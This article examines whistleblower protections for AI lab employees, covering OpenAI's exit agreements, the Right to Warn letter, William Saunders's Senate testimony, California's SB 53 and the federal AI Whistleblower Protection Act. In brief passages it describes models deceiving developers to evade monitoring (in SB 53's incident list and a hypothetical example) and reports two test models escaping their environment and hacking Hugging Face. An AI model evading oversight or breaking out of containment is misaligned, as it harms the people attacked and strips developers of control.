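# Whistleblower protections for AI lab employees, and whether they make research inside the labs more credible

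## Why AI lab staff asked for legal protection, and William Saunders's testimony to the Senate

A whistleblower is a current or former employee who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to someone able to act on it. Protecting whistleblowers in the artificial intelligence (AI) industry became a political issue in 2024, when staff of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, complained that their contracts kept them from warning the public about the systems they were building. California has since passed a law, SB 53, that protects some employees of the largest AI developers, and Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa has introduced a federal bill.

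Much of what the world knows about the risks of advanced AI comes from in-house research, meaning safety or policy research by employees on their own company's systems. These employees see test results, security weaknesses and release decisions before anyone else. Their employer writes their contracts, decides what they may publish, grants the shares that make up much of their pay, and can dismiss them. An outsider who reads a reassuring paper from a lab, or notices that the lab has published nothing about some danger, cannot easily tell whether the researchers were free to say otherwise. Whistleblower protection matters here because a statement is more credible when the person making it could safely have contradicted the employer.

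### What a whistleblower law does

A whistleblower law forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who makes a protected disclosure. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, harassment and any other penalty. Whether a disclosure is protected depends on what it contains and who receives it. An employee who is fired after taking evidence of fraud to a regulator may have a claim against the employer, but may lose that claim by taking the same evidence to a newspaper.

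Such a law places little burden on a company. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that an employer can comply just by not retaliating, without running new tests or holding back a product. They also argue that insiders remain useful where regulators already have other sources of information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since its reward programme began in 2012.

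The United States has no single whistleblower statute but a patchwork of laws, which Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Federal government employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a law. Private-sector employees are mostly protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most state laws cover only reports of illegal acts, with New York as an exception. California's general whistleblower statute, which Bullock and Arnold consider the most important existing protection for staff at leading AI companies, also covers only reports of illegal acts.

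That limit matters because few laws govern how a company develops AI. Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical case in which a routine internal test shows that a new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out cyberattacks capable of crippling critical infrastructure. Under pressure to match its competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to evade, releases the model and misdescribes the test results in public. A resourceful prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster, but before one it is very uncertain whether the company has broken the law. An employee who reported the test results in confidence to a government agency, and was fired for it, might have no legal recourse, and employees who know this have good reason to keep quiet.

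The law cannot protect every disclosure of a concern, because companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold accept that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. Much of the later argument over legislation is about which disclosures to protect.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the papers that OpenAI gave to departing staff. According to the passage that Willison reproduces, the papers barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. This kind of contract, called a non-disparagement agreement, reaches further than an ordinary confidentiality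 agreement because it covers criticism based on facts that are already public. The secrecy clause also meant that outsiders could not tell when a contract was the reason for a former employee's silence or mild remarks.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned and refused to sign. Time puts the equity at stake at about $2 million. He seems to have risked this money but not lost it. In a statement to Vox, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave the same assurance in a public post and added that he had not known about the cancellation provision but should have. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post.

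The documents make that last claim harder to accept. Business Insider reported that the language had been standard since 2019. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed it about a month before the story broke. Gizmodo reported that Altman's signature appeared on some of the papers containing the equity provisions, and that some employees had only a week to decide. His signature does not prove that he read every clause. But what he knew matters less than it might seem, because a threat to someone's savings can keep them quiet even if the company never carries it out.

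Within a week, on 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and it released most of them from the non-disparagement terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported one exception, for agreements in which the non-disparagement promise was mutual. Kwon apologised for the distress the company had caused. Bullock and Arnold observe that this changed one company's practice but not the law, so other AI companies could still ask their staff to sign the same terms.

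### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak duties to share it with governments, and none to share it with the public. Until governments oversee these companies effectively, the signatories wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

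1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators, and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. The company will support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public so long as they protect trade secrets.
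4. The company will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle treats public disclosure as a last resort. The signatories accepted that employees should begin with the anonymous process once an adequate one exists, but held that until then employees should stay free to go to the public. The independent organisation in the second principle would give staff somewhere to go besides the company's own board and a regulator that may not understand the technology.

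The signatories were asking for voluntary promises in all of this. The list of names suggests why they wanted more than goodwill, since the four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously.

The letter contained few specific charges. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one in the accompanying newspaper interview: Kokotajlo's claim that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Platformer suggested that the confidentiality agreements might explain why there were so few specifics. Microsoft denied Kokotajlo's claim but later reversed its denial, as Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) recounted in a letter to Altman that August. Outsiders learned that Kokotajlo was right only because journalists kept asking.

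### The complaint to the SEC and the letters from Congress

In June 2024, some OpenAI staff used existing law to file a formal, anonymous whistleblower complaint with the SEC. On 1 July they sent its chair, Gary Gensler, a letter asking for an investigation. The Washington Post (2024) made the letter public on 13 July. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive their right to whistleblower rewards under federal law. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explained that an SEC rule forbids companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency.

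The complaint therefore concerned the wording of contracts. The people who filed it were worried about dangerous AI, but the legal claim open to them was that OpenAI had obstructed reports about securities. The Post could not establish whether the SEC had opened an investigation. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

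Grassley, who had obtained a copy of the whistleblowers' letter, wrote to Altman on 1 August that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024). He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive language, how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, whether the company had granted it, and how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced.

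OpenAI had answered some of this the day before, in a letter to five other senators. By Warren and Trahan's account, the company told them that it had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" for staff concerns in March 2024, that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, and that its handbook now prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the handbook or an employment contract would prevail if the two conflicted. Without such numbers, an outsider has little basis for judging a hotline that the company runs itself.

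### What Saunders told the Senate

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses for its subcommittee hearing of 17 September 2024: Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher; David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta; and William Saunders. Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI on the team that studied how to keep AI systems under human control, and had resigned that February. He had signed the Right to Warn letter.

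Saunders's most concrete allegation, in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), was that for long periods OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This is first-hand evidence from his job, given under oath. He did not allege that anyone had taken a model, and he gave no dates or technical details. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reported that Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had also criticized the company's security, calling it too weak to stop foreign spies. Aschenbrenner believed that OpenAI had dismissed him for political reasons, while OpenAI said that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. The two accounts support each other, but outsiders could not check either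 without the company's records.

Saunders also testified that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in testing for dangerous capabilities. This was his judgement, and the written text contains no example. Under questioning, he explained that the company promised customers a release date, and the amount of safety work then depended on the time left. Toner added two cases from public reporting (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the approval of a joint safety board, and OpenAI had released GPT-4o the day before a Google event, amid staff concerns that OpenAI had not fully kept its safety commitments.

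The third allegation concerned the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up to find ways of controlling systems able to manipulate their supervisors or hide misbehaviour. Anyone could confirm that the team no longer existed. Saunders also said that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. The evidence for this was the public resignation statement of Jan Leike, the team's former head, and Kokotajlo's estimate, reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), that nearly half of the staff working on long-term risks had left within months. However, both men had connections to Saunders. Leike had been his manager, and Kokotajlo had signed the same open letter.

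Saunders thought it plausible that a company could build artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, in as little as three years. Asked at the end of the hearing for a prediction, he put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more, and said that many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms. His access to the company made him a good source on what his colleagues believed, but not on whether they were right. His remarks about current technology are now dated, because they concerned o1, a model that OpenAI had announced a few days earlier and that newer systems have since surpassed.

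OpenAI had replied to much of this before the hearing. In June it said it was proud of its safety record. In July its spokesperson Lindsey Held told The Washington Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" for GPT-4o, though she conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Saunders told the senators that OpenAI would say it was improving, but he and others who had resigned doubted that it would be ready in time.

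### The senators' questions about whistleblowing

Saunders wrote that if the senators wanted insiders to talk about problems, they had to make it "safe and easy", with a clear point of contact and legal protection. When Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked the witnesses to expand on this, Saunders described the exit agreement. He said it was unclear which parts of the government have expertise in which problems, and that an employee in that position wants to reach someone who understands the issue and has some power to act on it. He wanted protection to cover suspected harm to society as well as suspected violations of law.

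Mitchell said she had to teach herself when a report counts as whistleblowing and when it breaches a confidentiality agreement, and she suggested that companies explain this to new staff at orientation. An employee who gets it wrong, she said, faces the company's lawyers alone, possibly with no job and no money for a lawyer. Toner thought the underlying problem was the lack of regulation. Because many worrying practices are legal, a would-be whistleblower has to guess whether a concern is financial enough for the SEC's protections to apply.

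Toner had made a related point earlier, when Senator Josh Hawley read out Altman's previous testimony that OpenAI conducts extensive testing and engages outside experts before each release, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner answered that it could be an accurate description of the company's activities, and that the real questions were how much testing is enough and who decides. The same public statement would fit whether a safety team joined a project at the start or got the product a couple of weeks before launch, and only someone inside the company would know which had happened.

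Blumenthal then asked whether companies reward their staff for safety work. Harris recalled an acquaintance at Facebook who avoided safety teams because their best result is that nothing happens, which is hard to show in a performance review. Mitchell said that people who focus on safety and ethics are promoted more slowly than their peers, so they seldom reach positions where they could change how a company works. A ban on retaliation would not help them, because nobody is punishing them for reporting a problem.

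## California's SB 53 and what it protects

California passed SB 53 a year after Saunders testified to the US Senate. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, and asked a group of experts how the state should regulate the most advanced models. The group suggested protecting reports of risky conduct even where it is legal, such as releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Newsom signed the narrower SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

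Most of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) concerns what companies must disclose. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue count as "large" and must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

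These duties matter to whistleblowers because California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already protected any employee who reported a breach of law. SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework, so the statute now protects any employee who reports that too. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that lab staff have legal protection for the first time when they correct their employer's statements about safety frameworks and incidents, but only if they do so by telling the authorities.

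### Who may report what

SB 53 also adds sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code. These protect a smaller group, called covered employees, when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation of the law. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

The Labor Code lists four such incidents:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), and this causes injury or property damage.
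2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

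| | Any employee (section 1102.5) | Covered employee (section 1107.1) |
|---|---|---|
| What they may report | A breach of any law, including SB 53 | A breach of SB 53's transparency duties, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk |
| To whom | Any government or law enforcement agency; a person with authority over them; a colleague with authority to investigate | The Attorney General; a federal authority; a person with authority over them; another covered employee with authority to investigate |
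| Anonymous internal channel | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed at large frontier developers |

Covered employees also keep the general rights in the middle column. In both cases, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the report is true, but does not have to be right.

Nobody yet knows how many people count as covered employees. The Institute for Law & AI points out that anyone in information security helps to prevent the theft of model weights, so a broad reading could cover a large share of a lab's staff. A narrow reading might cover only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and until then an employee outside the safety team takes a risk by relying on section 1107.1.

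The law also bars a frontier developer from adopting or enforcing any policy or agreement that prevents covered employees from making these reports, and requires it to tell them about their rights. This would void a confidentiality clause that stopped a safety researcher from writing to the Attorney General, but not a non-disparagement agreement like OpenAI's. The definition of a covered employee does not mention former employees.

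### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report concerns to the company anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

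OpenAI voluntarily opened its anonymous Integrity Line in 2024. SB 53 makes such a channel a legal requirement and makes it harder for managers to keep bad news from the board. However, the law does not require companies to publish their internal reporting policies or disclose how many reports they receive, so outsiders still cannot get the numbers that Warren and Trahan requested from OpenAI.

Anonymity may also be hard to preserve. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a company could often guess who made a report, especially if only a few people are allowed to use the channel, and that the law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying. The law also does not define a "reasonable" process, so a company might have the channel run by its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

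Employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation applies only if they had reasonable cause for that belief, which is a stricter test. An employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company punishes them. The Institute for Law & AI does consider "reasonable cause" a fairly generous standard, and California already used it in its general whistleblower statute. The difference will matter most to employees who have seen only part of the evidence, who also have the most reason to ask a colleague to look into it.

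### What happens when a company retaliates

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. SB 53 sets out how the court must weigh the evidence:

1. The employee must show that the protected report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that this is more likely than not. The report need not have been the only reason, or even the main one.
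2. If the employee succeeds, the burden moves to the company. It must show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate and independent reasons even if the employee had reported nothing.

If a lab dismisses a researcher a month after they report to the Attorney General and blames missed deadlines, the researcher must first show that the report played some part in the dismissal. The lab must then show convincingly that it would have dismissed the researcher over the deadlines alone. The same rule applies to other employees who report a breach of law. It helps employees because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. Someone who reported anonymously may still struggle to show that the report played a part, since the company can reply that it did not know who made it.

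The court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. When deciding whether to issue the order, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. An employee who wins may recover legal fees.

Public penalties are much weaker for retaliation than for the other violations. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, misleads the public, does not report an incident or ignores its own framework. Retaliation is not on that list, and the Institute for Law & AI puts the penalty for it at no more than $10,000, under older provisions of the Labor Code. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.002% of a year's revenue.

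Any real deterrent therefore has to come from employees' own lawsuits, and lawyers disagree about what those are worth. In *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises employers that covered employees may seek damages for any harm they suffer. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the law never mentions back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, which whistleblower laws usually spell out. SB 53 also allows companies to send these disputes to private arbitration. Luskin adds that California's courts already let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy, and that this older claim may be easier to win because it does not involve SB 53's thresholds.

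### An example with two employees

Suppose a safety researcher and a pretraining engineer work at the same large frontier developer. The researcher's job includes handling critical safety incidents, while the engineer trains new models and has no safety duties. Both learn that a model disguised its actions from the company's monitoring software during ordinary work, and that the company skipped a test it had promised in its published safety framework.

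Skipping the test breaks SB 53, which requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. Both employees may report it to a government agency, such as the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services. They may also report it to a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The researcher also has a guaranteed right to use the anonymous channel.

If the researcher has reasonable cause to think that the deception reveals a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, the researcher can report it to the Attorney General the same day, even if the company has followed every rule. The Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports from companies, but it is not among the recipients for this kind of report.

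The engineer has to find a breach of law. If the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company must report it to the state within 15 days. On the third day the company has not yet broken that rule, so a report to the Attorney General has no clear protection. On the sixteenth day the engineer may report the company's failure to file if they have reasonable cause to believe it filed nothing. But these filings are exempt from California's public records law, so the engineer may have no way to check. The Institute for Law & AI sees one benefit, that this gives a company a reason to tell its staff when it has filed a report.

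If the company files on time, or correctly concludes that the deception did not raise the risk enough to require a filing, the engineer has nothing to report about the deception itself. SB 53 would not protect either employee if they told a journalist.

### What the legislature removed

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. The San Francisco Public Press found that legislators replaced dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final vote, and limited the protection to employees in safety roles. The same amendments removed independent audits and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Wiener's communications director attributed the changes to discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. Wiener said he could not recall the details,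 and his office declined to name the people involved.

The removal of contractors from the bill matters because AI companies often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection confirmed that the final text does not protect outside testers and auditors. Ganz and Koch, who both work on support for whistleblowers, make this one of their main complaints in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. They point out that a company can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an outside evaluator from warning a regulator, or even the company's own board. Some contractors may still qualify for protection. Greenberg Traurig tells AI companies to check their suppliers' practices, because California defines employment broadly and can treat two firms as joint employers of one person.

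Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing to the San Francisco Public Press. Gandhi said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that the labs had reasonable fears for their trade secrets. This is a better argument against protecting leaks to the press than against protecting contractors, because the law already protects only reports to officials and people inside the company. A contractor who writes to the Attorney General reveals no more to competitors than an employee does.

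Trade groups wanted to go further and leave the whistleblower section out. In a letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that California already had strong whistleblower laws and should not rewrite them for one industry. They wrote that existing laws set a clear standard by protecting reports of illegal acts, while researchers often disagree about what is risky and "specific and substantial danger" is open to interpretation. Their objection to the vague wording is fair, and the vagueness hurts employees too. But protecting only reports of illegal acts would leave out the cases that the governor's experts had described.

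Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the bill. In its letter, it listed the whistleblower protections among the bill's requirements and argued that common rules would keep labs from cutting back their safety and disclosure programmes under competitive pressure. Anthropic said it already followed many of the practices the law would require, so compliance would cost it less than it would cost a company starting from nothing.

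### How high the thresholds are

The San Francisco Public Press reported that SB 53 generally protects employees only after a danger has caused harm. The law's text does not support this for covered employees. They may report a catastrophic risk, which by definition concerns harm that has not happened yet. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, only determines who counts as a covered employee. The criticism fits other employees better, because they can report a company for hiding an incident, and most types of incident require that someone has already been harmed.

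Even so, the thresholds are high. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which supported an early draft, said a whistleblower would need a crystal ball to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires reasonable cause, not proof, but an employee deciding whether to risk a career may not find that reassuring. The Institute for Law & AI notes that New York's whistleblower law covers a serious danger to even one person. It also criticises SB 53's single-incident rule, under which a model that threatened hundreds of lives in separate places at different times might not qualify.

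SB 53 limits catastrophic risk to certain kinds of incident, which could exclude even very large harms. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a person directs falls outside the definition at any scale. Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical model, which could cripple critical infrastructure after a little manipulation, might therefore not present a catastrophic risk under SB 53. An employee at that company would do better to report a breach of its safety framework, if there was one. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin objects that such activity can be deadly, citing the atomic tests in Nevada.

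### Where a report goes

Covered employees may call the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. Officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review, but SB 53 adds no further confidentiality guarantee for reports to outside authorities. The law does not define "federal authority", and Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI doubt whether the term includes members of Congress.

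SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. The Right to Warn letter, by contrast, called for letting employees go public when other routes had failed. The legislature said it kept employees' reports out of public records because they may contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response to an incident. That is a sensible reason for employees to start with officials, but starting there makes the scheme depend on whether officials act.

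If a whistleblower's report reveals a breach of SB 53, the Attorney General can sue. SB 53's protection is strongest for reports of catastrophic risks where no law has been broken, but the Institute for Law & AI finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene in those cases. The office may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, but none of them has an obvious power to make the company change course.

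The Institute for Law & AI had raised a related concern in its comments on the governor's experts' *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). It suggested that handling disclosures properly might matter even more than preventing retaliation, and proposed a dedicated state office or hotline for AI. Lab employees seem to share the worry. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by Koch's own organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch do not say how many people answered, and people who respond to such a survey may be unusually worried. They also report that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI expert, and they think building this expertise could be the law's most important effect.

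### The first year

In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could name only two companies publicly known to be frontier developers, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Of these, it could name only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. The list is probably too short, because it depends on public information about how much computing power each company uses. It omits Anthropic, whose letter supporting the bill had described the company as one of the developers the bill would govern. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report on putting the law into practice, still treats which companies to cover as a question California has to settle. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027.

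In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state decided the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. If OpenAI had not, an ordinary employee could not have relied on the failure to report and would have needed to find some other breach of law. A covered employee could have argued that the break-in pointed to a much larger danger, but would have had to connect it to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

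Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law over SB 1047 had been a mistake. OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the company wants developers to monitor models still in training or testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This change would also help whistleblowers, because every new duty on the company gives all its employees another breach they may safely report.

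It is too early to tell how often employees have used the law, because their reports are confidential and the Attorney General's first annual summary is not due until January 2027. That summary will cover only reports from covered employees, in anonymous and aggregated form, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expects that it will not identify the developers concerned. Readers may therefore learn that someone in the industry reported a concern, but not whether it involved the lab whose safety research they are deciding how far to trust.

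## The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the versions that followed

The federal counterpart to SB 53 is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Grassley introduced in the Senate on 15 May 2025. His co-sponsors were fellow Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. The Institute for Law & AI traces the bill to the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. In his announcement, reproduced by Capitol Releases, Grassley said that too many people working in AI feel unable to speak up when they see something wrong. The bill has not become law.

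### What an employee could report

The U.S. Senate text would protect reports about two kinds of problem:

- **An AI security vulnerability** is "any failure or lapse in security" that could let someone acquire emerging AI technology, by theft or otherwise. The technology counts as emerging if it matched or exceeded the state of the art at the time of the lapse.
- **An AI violation** is either a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

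In each case the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the problem exists.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have interpreted it for about three decades. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the courts have not required a looming catastrophe before an employee may speak. The bill therefore has no equivalent of SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An employee in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case could reasonably believe that the model endangers national security and that its weak safeguards are an inadequate response.

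The words "failure to appropriately respond" do not appear in the law for government employees. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, call them unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to delete them. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both that there was a danger and that the company responded inadequately, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. This overstates the burden a little, since the employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But the wording also creates a timing problem, because a researcher who discovers a danger in the morning and writes to a regulator that afternoon may have no failure to report if the company has not yet had a chance to respond. Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk the same day.

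The bill's other weakness in coverage is that it includes breaches of federal law but not state law. A report that a developer had ignored its own safety framework, which breaches California law, would qualify only if the employee could connect it to a substantial and specific danger or a federal rule.

### Who could report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Coverage does not depend on whether their work involves safety, how much computing power the company has used or how much revenue it earns. The pretraining engineer in the earlier example would have the same federal rights as the safety researcher.

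Under the bill, whistleblowers could report to a regulator, the US Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor, or a colleague who they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. The bill also protects people who testify in or assist official investigations, including congressional ones.

Like SB 53, the bill does not protect anyone who goes to the press. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure if earlier reports produced no adequate action, if the danger is imminent and serious, or if official channels would clearly be futile. The first condition resembles the last principle of the Right to Warn letter. They concede that letting employees go straight to the public would be new in American law.

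### How the bill would be enforced

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not caused the delay in bad faith, the employee could sue in federal court and have a jury hear the case. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that Congress used the same two stages in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law against corporate fraud, and that the option to sue protects whistleblowers from the long delays common in administrative cases. As under SB 53, the employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the punishment.

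An employee who wins would get their job back with the seniority they would have had, along with twice their lost pay with interest and compensation that includes legal costs. Employees would generally have six years to sue, or three years from learning the important facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues read this as the later of the first two deadlines. This is not explicit in the bill, but the ten-year limit would otherwise have no effect.

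Employees could not waive these rights by contract. A company could not require arbitration before an employee seeks relief, whereas SB 53 does not rule out private arbitration.

Employees would still have to wait for their cases to be decided. SB 53 lets a court order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to give courts a similar power. They point out that delay is especially dangerous for employees on work visas, who may lose the right to stay in the country along with their job. Reinstatement two years later would do little for employees who have already had to leave.

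| | S. 1792 | SB 53 and California's general statute |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Covered employees for catastrophic risks; any employee for breaches of law |
| Subject matter | Security lapses exposing state-of-the-art AI; breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk; breaches of law, including SB 53 |
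| Recipients | Regulators, law enforcement, the US Attorney General, Congress, supervisors, colleagues able to act | For catastrophic risks, California's Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues; for breaches of law, any government agency, managers and certain colleagues |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs; jury trial; no forced arbitration | Court orders during the case and legal fees; other damages not spelled out; arbitration possible |

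OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the federal bill to California's law because the bill protects more people for a wider range of disclosures. But California's law is stronger in some respects. It requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports, which the federal bill does not. The federal bill also has no rule on keeping a whistleblower's identity confidential.

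### Saunders's security claim under the two texts

Neither text was in force when Saunders testified, but they would apply differently to his claim that he or hundreds of other engineers could have stolen GPT-4.

The federal bill directly covers Saunders's disclosure that engineers could have stolen GPT-4. The weakness he described was a lapse in security that could allow theft, and GPT-4 was among the most advanced models of its time. Saunders would not have had to show that anyone had taken the model, or that a thief could have done much harm with it. The bill covers former employees like him, and the Senate subcommittee he spoke to is an authorised recipient. Under the bill, OpenAI could not have used a confidentiality agreement to take these rights away. He could therefore have given the senators' staff the dates and technical details that his written testimony left out, and they could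 have asked OpenAI for the matching records.

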